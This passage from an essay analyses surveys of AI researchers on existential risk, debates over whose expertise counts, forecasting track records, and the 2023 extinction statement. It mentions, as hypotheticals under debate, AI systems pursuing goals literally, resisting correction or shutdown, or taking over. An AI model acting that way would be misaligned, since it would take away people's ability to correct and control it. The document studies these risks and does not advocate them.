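The questions cover severe disempowerment as well as extinction, which would include people surviving but permanently losing control of their future. They are therefore closer to existential risk than to extinction risk, though newspapers often report the results as a 5% chance of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer to the first question as 16.2%. This is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents think catastrophe is quite likely.

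The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2016, only 11% wanted it to have lower priority. But Grace defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, and her examples included making systems easier to interpret. So a researcher who worried only about unreliable medical software could reasonably want more of it.

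Grace showed AI researchers a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out a request to the letter, even if the result was not what people wanted. In 2016, 39% thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, rising to 54% in 2023. Yet 63% of the 2016 respondents thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and in 2023 respondents still did not generally think it more valuable. Many apparently thought the problem was real but could wait, much as LeCun had in 2015.

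### Smaller and newer surveys

Other surveys suggest somewhat less concern. Grace and colleagues summarise four of them:

- In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the question about long-run effects to authors from the same two conferences that Grace used in 2016 and 2022. Of 2,652 people, 524 took part, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.
- In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.
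- Also in 2022, Karger and colleagues asked a small panel of AI experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3%, with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%.
- In 2023, the Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". 72% were optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic.

The computational linguists' answers are probably the best evidence in these surveys for the consensus premise. Almost two thirds of them did not consider such a catastrophe even plausible, even though the question did not require superintelligence. But 36% did, which is a large minority for a view that, according to JASON five years earlier, most computer scientists considered "at best uninformed."

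*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey of the beliefs behind these numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a major machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through a safety fellowship. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

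In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Academics and industry researchers also agreed on average, so the result was not due only to the safety researchers in the sample. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about. They may have had nearer dangers in mind, since a catastrophe need not involve AGI or kill everyone.

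Field also tested how well people knew the arguments. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of Bostrom's two main theses, or had heard of it but knew nothing more about it. The least concerned people tended to know the least about such ideas. Field thinks this gap in knowledge influences how people assess the risk. Concern could also lead people to learn more, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about the risk.

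Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% chose a slower rate, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but opinion seems to have moved towards slowing development.

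The 2023 survey is still the usual reference for researchers' views on the likelihood of catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". The most-quoted figure is therefore three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since then.

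### Who answered and who did not

Most people who received these surveys did not reply, including about 85% in 2023. Of those who did reply that year, 58% thought high-level machine intelligence had at least a 5% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, on the scale of extinction. Depending on what everyone else thought, the share of all those contacted who held this view could be anywhere from under 9% to about 94%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but even the lower one amounts to more than 1,500 published AI researchers.

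To get a representative sample, Grace and her colleagues offered each person $50 and described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress" so that recipients could not easily decide whether to reply based on their opinions about risk. They also looked up public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted.

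The shortage of senior and industry researchers among respondents matters for the non-practitioner argument, because its supporters most wanted to hear from senior people and people who build products. However, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Among people with at least twenty years in their field, the share was 48%. So the shortage probably did not change the results much. Grace's team could not check whether people who deleted the survey email had different opinions from people with similar careers who opened it.

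Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. Before the discussion at a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the first extinction question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes part of the difference to self-selection, and part to changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys. Grace's respondents do not resemble that audience, since only 10% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

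Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought Grace had also contacted the wrong people. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she complained that the 2023 survey still left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. Mitchell had been invited to take part but did not reply, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that other busy people did the same, which would leave the survey with "more junior people".

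The citation figures partly answer Mitchell's point about seniority. On the choice of conferences, Grace and her colleagues could reply that they added four venues in 2023 and that researchers from these gave similar answers to the rest. But none of the four specialises in ethics, so this does not show what researchers at FAccT would have said, and they might well have given lower numbers. Even so, Mitchell's objection does little to support the consensus premise, because that premise is about people who build AI, and machine learning conferences are the obvious place to find them.

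Some researchers were suspicious of the sponsors. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people assumed. The funding is a good reason to read the survey questions closely. Her team has published them with the anonymised data.

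### How the wording changes the answers

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had signed the 2015 open letter, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run effects required this assumption, but the three extinction questions did not, and their medians were just as high or higher.

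Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied to such criticism that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a reasonable answer, but Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and this objection is harder to dismiss.

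Small changes in question wording changed the forecasts a lot. In 2023, people who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible chose a date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. In 2016, one group estimated a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. Another group, which had first considered individual jobs, put the chance that all jobs would be automated in that time at 0.01%.

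The answers about extinction are also inconsistent. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction, but a 10% chance that people would lose control of AI and this would cause extinction. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely.

The difference between the medians of 10% and 5% is less damning than it looks. Different people answered the two questions, and the shares giving at least 10% were close, at 51% and 47%, a difference that may be due to chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, those four percentage points were enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

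A more serious worry is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about existential risk from AI in two ways. Those who first saw examples of the odds of very unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower. If AI researchers were equally suggestible, many of their 5% answers could fall to levels most people would call negligible. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that technical training may protect researchers from the effect. After the 2016 survey, Grace had written that the 5% might be a "misuse of small probabilities".

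Reports can also misstate what survey answers mean. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report presented this as the probability of that scenario, although the experts had been asked to predict what the panel would say, not what would happen. This was a smaller mistake than Etzioni's, and the institute corrected the wording in November after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

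### Some risk, little urgency

A typical AI researcher gives a catastrophe on the scale of extinction a low but not negligible chance. The exact figure is uncertain, but Grace's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome stayed the same across three samples over seven years, and Zhang's figure was 2%. These results do not fit the claim that practitioners were not worried, unless being worried means thinking that catastrophe is likely. Sofge was right in 2015 that few researchers were worried in that sense, but an unlikely danger can still be worth worrying about.

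The same data also don't support the claim that experts agree humanity is doomed. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes were more likely still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists loses a lot of information.

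Grace and her colleagues also asked researchers to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". When the 2016 respondents described these misunderstandings, their most common complaint was that people underestimate how far away general AI is. These answers partly support JASON's report that such fears seemed uninformed to most people in computer science. Even so, many of the same people saw some risk of catastrophe.

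This may explain why Sofge and other journalists got the impression that practitioners were calm. A researcher asked to comment on Musk's warning about "summoning the demon" will probably talk about what Musk gets wrong. The reporter would have to ask for a probability to learn that the same researcher sees a one in twenty chance of disaster.

The critics claimed a consensus among practitioners, but the surveys support only the narrower claim that most did not consider the matter pressing. In 2016, most practitioners did not think Russell's problem was as valuable to work on as other problems in AI, and very few Fellows of the AAAI expected superintelligence within 25 years.

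It is less clear how much these opinions should count, because few respondents had thought hard about the subject. In 2023, those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median 9% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the risk may make it look more serious, or people who already find it serious may think about it more.

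## Whether building AI makes someone an authority on its long-run risk

The surveys show what AI researchers thought, but not how much their opinions should count. The authority premise is that practitioners are best placed to judge the risk. Engineers are better judges of a bridge's safety than a famous physicist is, partly because they have seen thousands of bridges stand and a few fall. Nobody in 2015 had comparable experience with superintelligent machines.

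### When experience makes judgement reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions were very good, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they settled on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

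Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They do not blame the experts, because history is too complex for anyone to predict that far ahead.

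A person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, but not whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thinks this makes professionals overconfident. They get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, become confident, and carry that confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

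AI researchers seem to be in this position. The risk question contains several smaller questions, and practitioners got very different amounts of feedback on them:

| Question | Feedback available to a practitioner in 2015 | Others with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Will this method work on this task? | Clear, within days or weeks | Few |
| What will AI be able to do in five years? | Clear but slow | People who study trends in computing |
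| When will AI match people at everything? | Only from earlier predictions that failed | Forecasters, economists, neuroscientists |
| Would a machine far abler than people resist correction? | None from such a machine | Decision theorists, philosophers, control engineers |
| Would companies and governments act in time? | Almost none | Political scientists, historians |

Only the first question clearly meets both conditions. Brooks's remark about getting things to work "at product level" also applies best to that question. He was right that people who have not built a product tend to underestimate the difficulty, but the long-run risk depends mostly on the other questions.

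This does not make Musk or Hawking better authorities, since they also had no feedback on the later questions and had much less on the first. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, not to reasoning from a good theory. An astronomer can use theory to predict an eclipse a century away, but nobody had a theory of AI progress that was nearly as good.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on Grace's first survey, points out that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been surprisingly steady. Progress in game-playing and computer vision looked similarly steady. AI experts could use such trends in their forecasts, and averaging many forecasts usually improves on a single one. This is a reasonable case for listening to practitioners about the pace of progress, though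 outsiders can also extrapolate from these trends.

### Trespassing on both sides

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) examines experts who judge questions outside their field. One example is Linus Pauling, a chemist who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, both of which Pauling had in chemistry but lacked in medicine.

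Hawking's case looks like Pauling's, and the non-practitioner argument more or less treats it that way. But Ballantyne is most interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers confidently without the other three is trespassing, even though geology is relevant.

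The long-run risk from AI is a question that spans several fields, as the table suggests, so practitioners who answered it confidently were also going beyond their expertise. When Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said that "we will always be in charge of our technology", he was predicting how institutions and people would behave as much as what robots would do. Unlike Hawking, Brady was an expert in one of the relevant fields, which is a real advantage but not enough to settle the question.

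Trespassers often reply that their skills carry over. Ballantyne is doubtful, because research on learning suggests that skills carry over well only between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed its depth, which was a small change in the task. In another study, historians interpreted documents about an American battle better than high school students did, and specialists in American history did best of all. Going from black holes to neural networks is a much bigger change. It is also a big change to go from labelling images to predicting how governments will handle superintelligence, and a researcher who does so has no track record to show that their skills carried over.

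Ballantyne leaves trespassers two fairly respectable options. They can make conditional claims, such as "if the other field shows this, then that follows". Bostrom does this in much of *Superintelligence*, where he asks what would happen if a machine had far more than human ability and a badly chosen goal. Trespassers can also work with someone from the other field, and Ballantyne suggests that "we should never trespass alone". Hawking wrote his May 2014 newspaper article with Stuart Russell, but he spoke to the BBC alone that December. Musk's tweets were neither conditional nor collaborative.

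Other writers are more accepting of epistemic trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that they also need to judge well when to defer and to whom. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. AI researchers who speak about AI risk are not trespassing if the subject falls within their expertise, but it is not obvious that it does.

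In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) describes many sceptical AI researchers as the "wrong experts" on AI risk, because knowing how to develop AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. He compares them to an expert on cement, who need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also complains that people listen to web developers and psychologists on AI safety, although they would ignore a lawyer's opinion on cancer.

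Letting AI safety researchers decide creates a new problem. Many of them chose the field because they were already worried, so their worry is to be expected. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he feels free to ignore astrologers because he doesn't think these are a reliable way to find anything out. A sceptic could take the same view of AI safety, but would have to show that the field's methods are unreliable, and Ballantyne warns that researchers are often too quick to dismiss work they know little about.

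### Talking about a science and doing it

The sociologist Harry Collins spent many years studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not do the experiments or work through the mathematics. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, and contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the science and add to it.

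The distinction allows for people who understand a field without practicing it. Someone who had spent years reading AI papers and arguing with AI researchers could follow a technical dispute and ask sensible questions without ever training a network. Bostrom is a plausible example. Hawking probably is not, since signing an article with an AI researcher involves much less contact with a field than Collins had.

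A reviewer in Physics World thought Collins and Evans overvalued the ability to talk about a field. The reviewer would choose a physicist from a different field to referee a technical paper on gravitational waves over a sociologist who could discuss the subject fluently, because the experience of "actually doing physics" would count for more than a qualitative grasp of the issues.

This is perhaps the best argument for the authority premise. A researcher who has trained many networks may notice problems in *Superintelligence* that a well-read philosopher would miss. For instance, Bostrom often writes as if designers give a machine its goal, but a network's behaviour comes from training, and its designers do not fully specify it. This objection deserves attention, and practitioners are more likely to think of it. They are still like the physicist from a different field, though, because nobody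 has contributory expertise in superintelligence.

### How a newspaper reader could choose

Most people who read about AI risk in 2015 had neither kind of expertise. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how such a person can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, each expert's credentials and recommendations, whether either has a reason to be biased, and how often each has been right before.

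Novices have trouble using experts' arguments directly because many of the premises are technical. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers back, that is modest evidence that the first expert knows more. Readers of Sofge's articles could not make this comparison, because he printed one side's short comments on celebrities and no exchange with Bostrom or Russell.

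Credentials and numbers seemed to favour the practitioners who were calm, but it is less clear which side conflicts of interest count against. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This can happen without anyone lying. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers have a similar conflict of interest, because their careers and share options depend on AI development continuing. That is fair, but the institutes that gave the warnings depended on donors who were worried about AI, so discounting everyone with an interest would have left few people to listen to.

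Goldman suspects that track records are the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice cannot judge today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions and they turn out to be right, novices have good reason to trust that person's next one. Enough time has passed to apply this test to predictions about AI.

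### The forecasting record

The best-known comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reported that experts' predictions of human-level AI were indistinguishable from non-experts', a finding that Brooks relied on in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. The public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

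The correction shows only that we can't tell from this dataset whether experts were better. Armstrong and Sotala also found that people most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to be exciting but late enough that they wouldn't have to explain a failed prediction any time soon.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) takes five predictions as case studies. Two of them cast some doubt on the premise that building AI makes someone an authority on its long-run risk. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, were too optimistic in hoping that a few scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. Hubert Dreyfus, a sceptical philosopher who did not build AI, argued in the 1960s that the methods of the day would soon run into trouble, and they did.

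Practitioners did better with specific tasks over a few years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades the predictions from Grace's 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The researchers' median forecast for a system that could sort unfamiliar objects into classes was around 2020, and one arrived in 2021. They expected computers to transcribe accented speech as well as people do by 2026, which happened in 2022. They expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a human by 2022, but it had not done so when the article appeared. The grading is subjective by the article's own account. Still, errors of a few years in either direction are respectable, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that practitioners would have some skill at this kind of question.

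The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger test between June and October 2022. According to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

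The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Their views did not converge after months of discussion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, with two smaller groups. One had eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other had eleven people who were concerned about the risk. The two groups disagreed about as much at the end as at the beginning.

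By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on them overall. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a chance of about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%.

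These results give the authority premise some support, since knowing about AI seems to have helped people predict its progress. The support is limited, because many of the tournament's experts studied risks and did not build AI. The results are also a problem for anyone who used the premise to dismiss the warnings, because the group that knew more about AI was more worried. But an accurate forecast about a mathematics test three years ahead does not show that the same person's forecast about extinction by 2100 is accurate.

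In spring 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming that it happens this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). These forecasts are only three years apart, and neither can be checked yet.

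### "Hundreds of years", seen from 2026

AI practitioners in the mid-2010s disagreed about AI timelines. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) collected some of their statements. Andrew Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. Geoffrey Hinton refused to make long-range predictions, saying "I don't think we can see much beyond five years".

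All three were leading practitioners, so a reader who deferred to practitioners would not have known whether to expect human-level AI in ten years or in several centuries. Hinton's answer looks the wisest of the three, and it supports neither side.

Their descriptions of the systems they worked with were mostly accurate. Image-captioning programs in 2015 did not understand babies, and Bengio's machines in 2016 learned slowly, one narrow task at a time. The researchers' mistake was expecting these limits to last. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, whereas in 2016 Bengio could truthfully say that nobody built AI that way.

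Some sceptics changed their estimates. In 2017, LeCun described superhuman AI as a long way off. In October 2024, he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", in a post that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites. The later estimate is still cautious, but it has very different implications for policymakers.

None of this proves that the warnings were right. Brooks said that nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years, and no machine has tried to take over the world since. Capable AI could turn out to be easy to control. But Brooks was confident mainly because machines could do so little, and that is largely no longer true. Good researchers with experience building AI evidently misjudged its next ten years, which should lower confidence in their predictions about the next hundred.

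### Discrediting a speaker and refuting a claim

Even if practitioners were the best judges, and Musk and Hawking knew nothing about AI, that would not make what they said false. In his 2019 essay, Russell quotes Oren Etzioni's explanation of why people fear new technology: "when we don't know, our fearful minds fill in the details." This may explain why some people worry about AI, but it has no bearing on whether a machine with a fixed goal would try to stop people from switching it off.

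Russell calls Etzioni's point a classic ad hominem, meaning an argument against the person instead of the claim. He also answers the charge of ignorance, pointing out that Hawking understood scientific reasoning, that Musk had supervised AI projects, and that it would be even less plausible to call Turing, Wiener, Good, Minsky and Gates unqualified. The list is a fair answer to that charge, but it is no more evidence about AI's risks than the charge was, because it still relies on who gave the warnings.

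It is sometimes reasonable to judge a claim by who makes it. Musk gave no reasons when he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so it was sensible to ask whether he was a reliable judge. Bostrom and Omohundro, however, gave arguments. Anyone can examine the steps of an argument, and they are equally good or bad whoever wrote them. Someone without the time or training to check the steps may have to rely on the author's reputation, but they can then conclude only that they don't know whether the argument works.

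People who argue that expertise in a field does not make someone an authority on its future often tell a story about nuclear physics, as Russell does in *Human Compatible*. Ernest Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and was probably the most respected nuclear physicist alive in September 1933, when he said in a speech in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in The Times the next day and was annoyed by it. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits or transforms one atom, releasing more neutrons that do the same to others. A working reactor followed in 1942 and the atomic bomb in 1945.

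The story shows that the best practitioner in a field can be very confident and badly wrong about what the field will soon make possible, but one example cannot show how often this happens. People retell it because Rutherford was wrong, and they don't retell the many occasions when an eminent scientist correctly called something impossible. Szilard also had a doctorate in physics, so he was not an outsider, and his idea worked only after practitioners made another discovery, the fission of uranium in 1938. For someone deciding whom to believe about AI in 2015, the story was a reason not to treat LeCun's or Ng's confidence as final, but it was no reason to think Musk would be proved right as Szilard was.

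### Counting calm and counting alarm

Practitioners' opinions can be useful evidence without being decisive, and a small calculation shows how. The numbers are invented. Imagine someone who starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk. This person thinks that practitioners would stay calm with probability 0.5 if the risk were real, since they might overlook it or prefer not to think about it, and with probability 0.9 if it were not. In 1,000 imaginary cases, this gives:

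| | Practitioners calm | Practitioners alarmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is real | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Risk is not real | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

If practitioners are calm, the person is in one of the 860 cases in the first column, and the risk is real in 50 of them, or about 6%. So Sofge was right to treat calm as evidence against the risk. But it only lowers the probability from 10% to about 6%, because practitioners were likely to be calm whether or not the risk was real. A 6% chance that a serious risk is real is still too high to ignore.

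Practitioners are alarmed in the 140 cases in the second column. The risk is real in 50 of those, or about 36%.

If practitioners' calm would lower the estimate, their alarm must raise it, because the two results, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the original 10%. Someone who would not be moved by alarmed practitioners therefore cannot consistently cite calm ones as evidence. Alarm would be uninformative only if practitioners were equally likely to be calm whether or not the risk was real, and in that case their calm would be uninformative too.

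How much weight practitioners' opinions deserve depends on what we assume about their incentives. Suppose they have strong reasons to stay calm, such as their salaries and pride in their work, and would stay calm with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.99 if it were not. If we started with a 10% probability that the risk is real, their calm would lower it only to about 8%, but their alarm, which would go against their interests, would raise it to about 69%.

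It also matters how many practitioners have made up their own minds. With the original numbers, a second calm practitioner who had judged the matter independently would lower the estimate further, from 6% to about 3%. Goldman shows that a second expert who simply follows the first adds nothing, however reliable the first one is. Even a second expert who sometimes disagrees adds nothing unless they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

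Bengio recalls that the risk "was not a subject" in machine learning, which suggests that much of the calm before 2017 was a shared habit rather than thousands of separate judgements. Likewise, if a hundred worried researchers had all taken the idea from one colleague without checking it, their opinions together would be no stronger evidence than that colleague's alone.

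## The 2023 extinction statement and what it changed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the first two signers listed. Eight years earlier, Erik Sofge had quoted Bengio to argue that people who understood AI were not worried about it.

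### Why it was one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept the 2023 statement short so that people could sign it even if they disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster or what to do about it. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message. The drawback is that signers committed themselves to very little. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that they did not specify what the risks were, how severe they were or who should reduce them. But the statement they signed did use the word "extinction", which the 2015 open letter had avoided.

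The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a department are worried about extinction, and each of the 40 believes that almost nobody else is. None of them speaks for fear of looking foolish, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't worried. They could learn the number from an anonymous survey. A public list of names would also show them which colleagues they can talk to, and that everyone else has seen the same list.

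Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. Stuart Russell had said much the same about his senior colleagues in 2014, but the only evidence then was his word. The signatures are much stronger evidence. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, his announcement on the forum LessWrong, Hendrycks said he hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

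### Who signed

Hendrycks first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread to the big AI companies, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre verified signatures by email or personal contact. Roose reported more than 350 signers on the first day.

A later version of the list has about 690 names. The centre labels roughly 310 of them (about 45%) "AI Scientists" and about 377 "Other Notable Figures". The examples below come from the list and the press release.

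| Type of signer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pioneers of neural networks | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio |
| Textbook authors | Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (AI), Ian Goodfellow and Bengio (deep learning), Andrew Barto (reinforcement learning) |
| Builders of well-known systems | David Silver (the Go program AlphaGo), Ilya Sutskever (the GPT models behind the chatbot ChatGPT) |
| Heads of AI companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
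| Academics in other fields | Martin Hellman (cryptography), Alan Robock (climate science), Peter Singer (philosophy) |
| Public figures | Bill Gates, Kersti Kaljulaid (former president of Estonia), the musician Grimes |

The centre's labels are rough. It lists Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as "Other Notable Figures". Its "AI Scientists" include a director of marketing science at Meta and Max Tegmark, one of the physicists who wrote the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking. But most of the 310 are professors of computer science or research staff at AI companies, and hardly anyone would dispute that they are practitioners.

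Several signers had been on different sides in 2015. Gates and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, whose views VentureBeat had contrasted, both signed. So did Daniel Dennett, who had compared the idea of machines taking over to an urban legend. Signers gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind or was worried about a different danger. At least five of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 also signed, although that paper had deliberately left out extreme scenarios.

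Of the famous outsiders who warned about AI in 2014 and 2015, only Gates signed the 2023 statement. Hawking had died in 2018, and neither Elon Musk nor Nick Bostrom signed. Musk had signed a Future of Life Institute letter that March calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. No leader of Meta signed the 2023 statement, though at least one of the company's AI researchers did.

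### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason. Another was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought this was very close.

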